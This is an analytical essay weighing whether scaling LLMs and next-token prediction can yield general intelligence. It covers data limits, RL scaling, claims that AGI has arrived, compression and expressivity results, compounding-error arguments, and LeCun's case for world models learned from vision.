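The formula has a separate term for data, so building a larger network can make up for a shortage of text only up to a point. On both fits in the table above, a model of unlimited size trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a higher loss than a model only ten times Chinchilla's size trained on ten times as much text.

Larger models need enormous amounts of text. Using one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best training set would be 26.5 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters and 292 trillion for one with ten trillion. Developers can reuse text, and Chinchilla went through Wikipedia 3.4 times during training. However, the team claimed that its results would hold for other collections of text only when the model saw each text no more than once, so repeated text may be worth less than the formula suggests.

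The familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter does not ease the problem. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company also pays each time somebody uses the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. The company therefore has a reason to train a smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter, which uses up text even faster.

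Progress could continue after the text runs out. Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels allows for a replacement. Developers could train on images, video and other recordings, or use reinforcement learning, which needs problems with checkable answers rather than more human writing. A defender of scaling who relies on either is no longer claiming that an LLM in the narrow sense is enough.

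### Scaling reinforcement learning

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, says that reinforcement learning (RL) now improves with scale just as pretraining did. In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel objected that RL, unlike pretraining, had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei answered that other companies had published results showing that performance on mathematics contests was "log-linear" in the length of training, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of RL tasks.

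Log-linear means that the score rises by the same amount each time training is multiplied by the same factor:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(amount of training)

If b is 15, going from 1 unit of training to 10 adds 15 points. Going from 10 to 100 adds another 15, but takes ten times as much additional training. The relation cannot hold forever on a test with a maximum score. It also describes performance on the tasks in question, whereas AGI requires the ability to do tasks the model wasn't trained on. Amodei gave no figures for Anthropic's own results, so outsiders cannot check how steep the line is or how the slope varies between tasks.

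Amodei expects RL to lead to general ability because of what happened in pretraining. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, learned from a narrow body of literary text and, according to Amodei, did not generalize well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web. Amodei recalls that a model given a list of house sizes and prices could continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem. He expects RL to generalize in the same way as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says RL does not aim to teach every skill, just as pretraining did not aim to show the model every possible sentence.

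The analogy has an important weakness. The web already contained a huge variety of text, and every page supplied its own correct answers. For RL tasks, somebody has to build an environment and a reliable check, which is easy for a program that must pass tests and hard for a novel. Amodei acknowledges that his remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He says that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gives no measurements in the interview.

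### Amodei's seven factors

The broader theory behind Amodei's view is older than ChatGPT. He told Patel that he still holds a hypothesis he had in 2017 and set out in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it, clever new methods matter much less than a short list of things, which he recalls as having seven items:

1. the amount of raw computing power;
2. the quantity of data;
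3. the quality of the data, which must also cover a broad range;
4. the length of training;
5. an objective that can keep improving the system as it scales, such as predicting text or reaching a goal for a reward;
6. and 7. techniques that keep the calculations numerically stable.

Amodei's list includes neither transformers nor text. He says that the hypothesis "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular", and that he also had in mind robotics and game-playing systems such as AlphaGo. The hypothesis therefore does not imply that AGI needs a language model. If somebody proved that text cannot teach a model enough about the physical world, he could propose adding video, citing the third item on his list.

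This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute. RL was already on the list, so its success supports the theory, but choosing an objective is a choice of method, and the list gives no way to tell which objectives will work. A fair test would be to fix the objective and the kind of data, and see whether more computing power keeps improving an ability that AGI requires. It would count against the theory if an ability did not improve until somebody invented a new technique, and then improved without much more computing power or data.

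Amodei thinks that pretraining and RL, together with the model's ability to learn from a long prompt, "may just be enough" to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center". He means systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do digital work through the same interfaces as people. He is claiming that LLM-based systems may be sufficient to meet a standard well above the psychometric definition, though he immediately adds that he does not know for sure. He considers lasting learning on the job useful but perhaps not essential, and expects developers to achieve it anyway.

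He gave about a 90% chance of reaching that standard within ten years, and called one to three years "a hunch", with odds more like 50/50. The ten-year estimate allows time for new methods, so it is hardly a claim about LLMs. The one-to-three-year estimate depends far more on the existing approach, because it leaves much less time for a new one.

His view also includes some indirect sufficiency. Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work overall by 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, and expected the effect to compound. Patel asked why the company with the best coding model had then not pulled away from its rivals. Amodei replied that the advantage had only just become large enough to notice. A 20% gain still fits Byrnes's comparison of LLMs with ordinary programming tools, so it falls well short of indirect sufficiency.

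### OpenAI's leaders

OpenAI has used the word AGI more readily but defined it less precisely. At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

Brockman's statement implies that an LLM-based system with reinforcement learning and tools is enough for AGI, since Astra is such a system. But without a standard for what counts as AGI, no result could show that he is wrong.

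On 1 December 2026, at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he also expected progress to accelerate again in 2027. He did not tie the forecast to larger models, more reinforcement learning or any other particular change, so it supports a claim about OpenAI's prospects more than one about LLMs.

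A day earlier he had called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. In the post that NDTV Profit reproduces, he wrote that monitoring and alignment (making systems behave as intended) would be the immediate limits on progress. He did not mention a missing scientific idea or a shortage of data. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with Brockman, also anticipates superintelligence and says that people must make deliberate choices about it. Both statements show that OpenAI's leaders are planning as if the current approach might lead to superintelligence, but neither gives a reason to believe that it will.

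### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, and three colleagues make the strongest claim. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, they answer yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Unlike Brockman, they define general intelligence, using a common informal definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Their conclusion requires no further scaling, because it is about the frontier LLMs of early 2026, with whatever post-training these had received. If they are right, LLM-based systems are sufficient for AGI under that definition. It would not follow that next-token prediction alone is enough, or that AGI could not be built another way.

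Some defenders of scaling argue that current LLMs should count as generally intelligent. People judge each other's intelligence by conversation, behaviour and success in solving problems, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test is decisive, but evidence builds up. On this view, it would be unfair to demand more of a machine, and current LLMs have provided more evidence than people usually ask of one another.

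Erika Johnson, of UC San Diego, describes three levels of evidence in the comment. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is roughly what a Turing test requires. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which almost no human achieves. Chen and colleagues hold that frontier LLMs have reached the lower two levels, and that AGI does not require the highest.

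They also reject several supposed requirements. They answer the objection that LLMs learn inefficiently by saying that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed one (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the comment by the philosophy blog Daily Nous). This conflicts with Chollet's definition, which treats the faster learner as more intelligent. They argue that a system could be intelligent without setting its own goals, and compare one that acts only when asked with the Oracle of Delphi. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, because people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio.

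In early 2026, at about the time *Nature* published the comment, Amodei said of the same generation of models, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," even though he has commercial reasons to praise them. He and Chen and colleagues disagree mostly because they use different standards for AGI. An early-2026 model could do well on most of the tasks that Chen and colleagues list without being a Nobel-level researcher who can work alone for weeks.

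### Objections to that claim

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that high performance is not enough for AGI, and argue that the comment changes the term's meaning. They say it originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and they cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments. Tests measure narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train for them.

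An older definition of AGI isn't necessarily correct, but a change in the term's meaning would matter, because an announcement that AGI has arrived gets much of its force from what people have long taken the term to mean. GPT-5 fell far short of AGI on the psychometric definition, which comes from researchers whom Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite in support of their own position.

The critics' evidence from the economy is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. Such a figure depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. Amodei told Patel that large companies take many months longer than individual developers to adopt a tool, because of legal, security and purchasing procedures. The studies of workplace tasks that the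 critics cite first appeared in 2023, before reasoning models existed.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a better argument about how models reach their answers. In one experiment, people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. They often reached the same verdicts but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident verdict even when the material flagged the uncertainty. Agreement on the final answers had hidden this difference. The result undermines the inference that a model has the same ability as people because it gives a few of the same answers. It is a weaker objection to judging intelligence by behaviour in general, since overconfidence is itself a behaviour that a better test can detect, as this one did.

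The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further in the comments on Daily Nous, arguing that intelligence cannot simply consist in giving the right outputs. He imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. The table would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. No such table could exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of only 100 tokens. Maudlin accepts that the table is impracticable but says this is beside the point, because the example concerns what intelligence is.

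Chen and colleagues could accept the example and still treat behaviour as evidence, since nobody will ever encounter such a table. Maudlin replies that inferring intelligence from behaviour means looking for the best explanation of everything known. A shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that the shop also sells convincing imitations. Similarly, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text is a reason to want stronger evidence from it than from a person. The real disagreement is about how much stronger that evidence should be. Fluent conversation counts for little, because such training would produce it anyway. A correct solution to a new and difficult problem counts for more, because imitation alone is less likely to explain it.

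Another commenter, Daniel Story, found a tension in the comment, which defines AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do but dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Some of those tasks involve controlling movement and dealing with physical surroundings, so the alien on the radio might be intelligent without meeting the comment's definition of AGI. Chen and colleagues could reply that motor control is not cognitive, or that "almost all" tasks allows for the exception. Either reply would resolve the tension, but it would narrow the claim to LLMs having reached AGI for thinking that can be done through text and images. Many people who doubt that LLMs are enough could accept that claim.

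## Can next-token prediction produce general intelligence in principle?

No test of one model can show whether next-token prediction has a limit, so an answer in principle has to come from the training goal or the design of the network. The best-known argument in favour is that predicting text well enough requires understanding it. Critics have replied with results from the theory of computation, a formula for how mistakes build up in long answers, and a claimed proof that no machine can learn human-like intelligence from data.

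### Prediction as understanding

In March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release, Ilya Sutskever explained to Jensen Huang why he thought better prediction meant better understanding. His example, in the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and begins to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the name. It needs to have followed the clues to do this, because the name can't be predicted from the book's style alone.

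The example illustrates a general argument. Much of what people write depends on reasoning or on facts about the world, so predicting it reliably requires reaching the same results. Pretraining rewards every improvement in prediction. A model that predicted well enough would therefore have to do whatever thinking the text depends on, and its abilities would be general because people write about nearly everything. In an interview with Patel that month, Sutskever said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

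He had some early evidence. Before GPT-1, OpenAI trained a small network of an older design to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit came to track whether a review was favourable, so learning to predict text can evidently produce a concept that isn't part of the training goal.

Training won't necessarily produce every concept that perfect prediction would need. Tracking a reviewer's mood improves predictions throughout a review, but knowing the murderer's name in a detective novel may improve the prediction of only a few tokens. Suppose the novel has 120,000 tokens and ten suspects. A model that gives each suspect an equal chance has a loss of 2.3 on the crucial name, while a model that has solved the case has a loss near zero. Averaged over the whole book, solving the murder lowers the loss per token by about 0.00002, compared with a total of nearly 2 for a model like Chinchilla.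 A slight improvement in predicting punctuation could lower the loss more. A model can also improve its guess in easier ways than solving the case, such as favouring the least likely suspect or memorizing a review that gives away the ending.

A defender can plausibly reply that the same skill at inference also helps with court reports, proofs and many other texts, so one novel understates its value. But the argument then depends on how often reasoning improves prediction in real data and how easily training can find it, neither of which is established by the detective story.

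The Decoder reports that Adam Brown, a physicist and Google researcher, also defended next-token prediction in a debate with LeCun by comparing minimizing prediction error to maximizing offspring in evolution. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that the training goal is too simple to produce intelligence. It is a much weaker reason to expect success, since evolution has also produced millions of species without human-level intelligence.

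Patel asked whether a system trained to predict people could ever surpass them. Sutskever thought it could, because a good enough network, if asked what a person of great insight would do, might extrapolate to a person who has never existed. Prediction can also be harder than writing. An author can multiply two large prime numbers and write the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model has to factor the product, which the author never had to do. Perfect prediction could therefore require more than human ability. However, nobody knows a practical way to factor very large numbers on an ordinary computer, and parts of perfect prediction may require more computation than anyone could afford.

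### Compression, and what a limited predictor can learn

Sutskever also describes training as compression, and the link between prediction and compression is mathematically exact. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, software can store that token in about log₂(1/p) bits. The usual method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each token, keeps a fraction of the current interval equal to that token's probability. If the first token has a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.25, the remaining interval is 0.125 wide, which takes about three bits to identify. Better predictions leave a wider interval and a shorter code. Over a long text, the code's length is almost exactly the total training loss expressed in bits. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 corresponds to about 2.8 bits per token.

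In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla to compress data very unlike its training text. It shrank patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the specialized format PNG, and recordings of speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. A much smaller transformer trained only on Wikipedia shrank Wikipedia to 17% but more than doubled the size of the photographs, so training on next-token prediction doesn't automatically produce this breadth.

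These figures don't count the model itself, which is needed to decompress the file. If the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 are included, the compressed version of a gigabyte of Wikipedia is 14 times the size of the original. Good compression is also a doubtful sign of intelligence by itself, since FLAC, a conventional audio compressor, reduces speech to less than a third of its size without being intelligent. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) provides better evidence. It found that LLMs that compress text better also tend to score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. This correlation supports OpenAI's use of loss to compare models.

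Ray Solomonoff defined the best possible predictor in 1964. It combines the predictions of every possible program, giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Its total loss over a text exceeds that of any ℓ-bit program by at most ℓ bits. If the best predictor of English were a one-megabyte program, Solomonoff's method would incur at most one megabyte of extra loss in learning to match it, however long the text. But as *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) notes, no computer can carry out the method.

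The results change considerably when programs must run in a reasonable time. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved that a good, efficient next-token predictor is equivalent, to within two bits, to a good, efficient compressor that preserves alphabetical order. The equivalence probably fails for compressors that scramble the order. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, an efficient program can compress some data perfectly even though every efficient next-token predictor does badly on the same data, with an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the data's length.

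We can therefore infer very little about practical predictors from perfect ones, because data can have a simple explanation that no predictor with a realistic amount of computation could use. But Mazor and colleagues constructed their data to be difficult, and a person would do no better at predicting it. Their theorem leaves open whether LLMs can learn to predict human writing as well as AGI would require.

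Limited computing power can force a predictor to learn more. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Patterns such as "gliders" appear and move across the grid. A predictor with unlimited computing power could run the rules and would never need the concept of a glider. One with less computing power does better by learning which objects appear and how they move. This helps Sutskever's case because it gives a reason for a limited predictor to develop useful concepts. Finzi and colleagues add that a model may extract a great deal of structure from its data that doesn't help with a particular new task.

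Sutskever himself never claimed that current methods were certain to be enough. In March 2023 he told Patel that the existing paradigm would go very far but quite likely wouldn't be the form AGI took. In a second interview with Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*), he doubted that scaling up 100 times would transform everything, and said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

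### What a transformer can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. One with 80 layers does 80 rounds of computation to choose its next token, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand. A longer question adds work to each round but doesn't add rounds. This is a problem for any task in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

Computer scientists describe the limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if a circuit can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These are logic gates and threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are on. Such circuits can add and multiply long numbers because much of the work can be done at the same time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) concludes that essentially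 all known results place transformers that answer without writing out intermediate steps inside TC⁰.

Following five cups through a long series of swaps is probably outside TC⁰, and so is deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. Most specialists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes these problems belong to, but nobody has proved it. The limit applies to a fixed model given ever longer inputs, so it does not predict how many swaps it will take for a real model to start failing.

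AGI would have to handle long chains of dependent steps, so if the conjecture is right, a transformer that always answers immediately cannot be AGI. This applies to very few of the systems people now use. Each token a reasoning model writes while working on a problem becomes input for the next, so the text serves as memory and the number of rounds of computation is no longer fixed.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. Let n be the length of the question and t(n) the number of intermediate tokens the model may write. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they showed that

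TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens, and TIME(x) is the set that a Turing machine, a standard model of a step-by-step computer, can solve in about x steps. The first part of the formula means that a transformer can carry out t steps of any Turing machine program by writing t tokens. Each token records one step, including what the machine wrote and where it moved. The transformer finds the current contents of a memory cell by using attention to look up the last token that recorded a change to it.

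| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Probably little more |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can, such as following the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It includes most of what people regard as practical computation. So a transformer that can write out enough intermediate steps has no special disadvantage compared with other computers on these problems. However, the number of steps can be very large. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for checking whether two points are connected needs a number of tokens proportional to the square of the input's length, which is on the order of a million for an input of 1,000 tokens and 100 million for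 one of 10,000. They say that a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical with a large model. Their proof that transformers can solve these problems also uses an idealized form of attention and slightly non-standard layers.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may have no practical way to find them from a limited set of examples. In cryptography, for instance, a pseudorandom generator uses a short secret key to produce a long sequence that looks random. A transformer with the key stored in its weights, and enough space for intermediate calculations, could predict the sequence perfectly. But if the generator is secure, no computationally feasible training method could find those weights from the sequence alone, because doing so would break the generator.

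Some of the difficulty remains for ordinary reasoning, even though it is not encrypted. People often publish a conclusion without the working that led to it, so pretraining data contains few examples of that working for a model to copy. In reinforcement learning with a reward only at the end, the model may take thousands of actions before it gets any feedback, and if no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) is part of a newer line of work that tries to prove what a network will learn through training, which is harder than proving what it can represent. The expressivity results remove one objection to LLMs but give little positive reason to expect that LLMs will lead to AGI.

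### Compounding errors

LLMs are autoregressive, meaning they generate each token from the ones before it. LeCun has argued for years that this dooms them. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he said such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

His argument is short, and *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese web page, reproduces the posts in which he set it out. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the "tree" of correct answers. If that probability is always the same, and the answer can never return to the tree, then

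P(an n-token answer is correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is correct 36.8% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is correct 0.0045% of the time. LeCun accepts that training can reduce the error rate but says it cannot eliminate the problem, and concludes that solving it would require a model that is not autoregressive.

The arithmetic is right, but it sets no particular limit on length. Success falls to 50% at an answer length of about 0.69/e, where e is the error rate per token. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) puts this length at about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1% and 700 for 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles the length. The formula also applies to anything that works in steps, including a person doing a long calculation by hand. People still finish such calculations, mainly because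 they check their work.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. Suppose the model still gets one token in a thousand wrong on average, but all the errors occur in the 10% of answers where it has misunderstood the question. It then gets one token in a hundred wrong in those answers and none in the rest, so its success rate is about 90% at both 1,000 and 10,000 tokens.

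*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes a different change, dividing tokens into a few "key" tokens, on which the answer's coherence depends, and a large majority that are nearly always right. If a 10,000-token answer has 100 key tokens with an error rate of 0.1% each, and errors elsewhere are negligible, it will be correct about 90% of the time. This improvement comes from assuming far fewer errors overall. At the same average error rate, concentrating independent errors on a few tokens would make a fully correct answer slightly less likely. Under this proposal, success depends on the number of key tokens rather than the total number of tokens, but it still falls exponentially with total length if longer answers contain proportionally more key tokens.

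The assumption that errors are permanent is the least realistic. A model that writes a false step, notices it and corrects it can still finish with the right answer. Let r be the chance, at each token, that a model which has gone wrong gets back on course. In the long run, the proportion of the time it is on course is

r / (r + e)

If e is 0.001 and r is 0.01, the long-run figure is 91%, and further length does not change it. If r is 0.0001 and e is unchanged, the long-run figure is 9%.

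| What happens to errors, at an average rate of 0.1% | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and permanent | 37% | 0.0045% |
| Permanent, but confined to a tenth of answers | 90% | 90% |
| Repaired with a 1% chance per token | 91% | 91% |
| Repaired with a 0.01% chance per token | 39% | 9% |

LeCun's (1 − e)ⁿ still holds if e counts only the errors that the model never repairs, but then e could be extremely small, and nobody can work it out from how often a model chooses a bad token. A more recent version of the argument, in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), explicitly states the assumption that adding more tokens never brings a wrong output closer to a right one. For code, the paper suggests measuring the distance from a right answer by the number of failed tests, but a coding system that runs the tests and fixes a bug reduces that number.

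LeCun's supporters sometimes attribute the decline instead to one mistake taking the model into text unlike its training data, where further mistakes are more likely. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that unfamiliar text need not be false or incoherent. Each side is probably right in some cases, since models sometimes recover from an error and sometimes build on it. The compounding argument is strongest for long tasks in which errors are hard to notice or can't be undone, as when a model emails the wrong person.

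### What task horizons add

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured how models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%.

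For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. If the model had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, its success rate on a task of t minutes would be 2^(−t/289). It would then reach 80% on tasks of

289 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 93 minutes

METR estimated the model's 80% horizon on the same tasks at 27 minutes. The model was therefore much less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate fitted to its 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply. A constant rate fitted to the 80% horizon instead would give only 9% success at 289 minutes. As tasks get longer, success therefore falls sooner than LeCun's formula suggests, and then much more slowly.

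This counts against a single constant failure rate per minute of human time, but it doesn't show that the model corrects its mistakes. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mix of tasks the model nearly always passes and tasks it nearly always fails would also flatten the curve, even if every error were permanent. Both horizons also come from one fitted curve, and their margins of error are wide because the suite contained few very long tasks.

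Horizons also don't test the formula as LeCun stated it, because they are measured by how long a task takes a human, while his formula uses the number of tokens the model generates. A model might finish five hours of human work with a short program that it has effectively memorized, or it might generate hundreds of thousands of tokens on a puzzle that takes a person ten minutes. Testing his version would require the number of tokens in each attempt and a way to decide which errors were fatal.

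### The claimed proof that learning is intractable

The most ambitious argument against machine learning as a route to AGI applies not only to LLMs. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claimed to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the computing power it requires grows so fast with its size that no realistic amount would be enough.

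They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a stated limit, that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than random choice would. If 1% of all possible behaviours would be suitable in a situation, the program has to succeed slightly more than 1% of the time. Her search for the program is also allowed to fail most of the time. They reason that if a task this easy is intractable, building real human-like AI must be harder still.

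The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples and guarantees that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, she could solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly by running it on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Nobody can solve the problem quickly, so according to the proof, she has no such method.

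Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the meaning of D changes during the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The reduction requires this generality because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance may have nothing to do with people. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, which computer scientists have essentially known since the 1980s. A method could fail on some of these distributions and still succeed on human behaviour.

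Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that image recognition on ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks have been doing it since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than average grey.

Van Rooij and colleagues say they made Dr Ingenia's problem easier than the real one, so the real one must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that they made it easier in some ways but harder in another, because her method has to work for any distribution. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves, just as ordinary photographs have regularities that random dots lack.

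The proof might be repairable if some human behaviour were as hard to learn as the worst distributions. People can carry out algorithms, including encryption algorithms, and no learner could predict the encrypted text without the key. Guerzhoy doubts that this repairs the proof. People can do little of this in their heads, so they write down intermediate steps, which would make learning easier if the data included them. Many of the algorithms also exist as published code. Without the steps or the key, the task would be impossible, but no person could do it either, so an AGI would not need to.

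A successful proof of impossibility would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a design well suited to images. Nobody has shown that the transformer, or any other design, is similarly suited to human thought, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence is feasible. But a proof of impossibility would have to rule out every suitable design, which would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour that nobody has.

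## Does general intelligence need a model of the physical world that text cannot give?

LeCun accepts that LLMs are strong at code, mathematics and law, where language supports the reasoning. His main objection concerns knowledge of the physical world. Children know that cups fall and doors swing long before they can read about either, and LeCun thinks a machine needs the same kind of knowledge to reach human-level intelligence. Researchers call this a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions.

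He proposed a design for such a machine in 2022, and is now developing it at his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. His February 2026 speech, as the Hindustan Times reported it, contains an argument with four steps:

1. A system that acts has to predict the consequences of its actions.
2. LLMs cannot do this.
3. They cannot learn it from text, because all the text on the internet is tiny compared with what people see.
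4. Training the same kind of model on video will not help, because generative methods suit language, which consists of discrete symbols, and fail on continuous, noisy data.

In June he argued less categorically that language models are the wrong route, telling a Paris conference that building better ones could be one path but was "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

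### Counting bytes

LeCun puts all public internet text at about 10¹⁴ bytes, and says that a child takes in roughly as much through the eyes in the first four years of life. A short multiplication gives the second figure. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, or 58 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them. If each fibre carries one byte per second, the total is

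5.8 × 10⁷ seconds × 2 × 10⁶ fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The rate per fibre is the least certain of these numbers, and the total is proportional to it. For comparison, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 100,000 years to read 10¹⁴ bytes of text.

The two totals don't show that an LLM has too little data, because they are about equal. Taken literally, they imply that a model trained on all public text has had as much experience as a four-year-old, which is enough for a child to understand cups and doors very well. LeCun's conclusion also depends on the assumption that a byte of text teaches less about the physical world than a byte of vision. He appears to believe this. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports him arguing in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all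 the text online.

Counting bytes cannot establish the premise, though it may be right. Bytes measure storage, and much of what reaches the eyes is repetitive, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 1.5 billion bits per second, while a streaming service can send a good copy with 5 million. The signal in the optic nerve can't be compressed as much as that video, because the retina has already condensed the output of more than 100 million light-sensitive cells. Text is repetitive too. At Chinchilla's predicted loss, a token of about four bytes (32 bits) needs only 2.8 bits.

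Compressed size is not the right measure of how much a system can learn from data either. No software can compress random static, yet there is nothing to learn from watching it. A self-supervised system learns from the regularities that make ordinary video compressible, so video's redundancy partly supports LeCun's argument.

The people who write text have already learned about the world, so a sentence like "Oil floats on water" can sum up many observations. But writers leave out what every reader knows. Few books explain how far a full cup can tilt before it spills, or what a sleeve does when an arm goes into it, and more books of the same kind would not fill the gap. These omissions support LeCun's case better than the byte count does.

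People born blind receive none of the visual data in his comparison and still become generally intelligent, so vision can't be necessary. But they touch and hear things, move among them, and feel the results of what they do. Nobody has learned about the world from text alone, so human development cannot show that text is enough.

LeCun also says the 10¹⁴ bytes equal about 30 minutes of YouTube uploads. If so, visual data is plentiful, and Gemini's developers can use it as well as he can. The data argument therefore counts only against LLMs in the narrow sense, unless he is also right that generative models cannot learn properly from video.

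### How JEPA works

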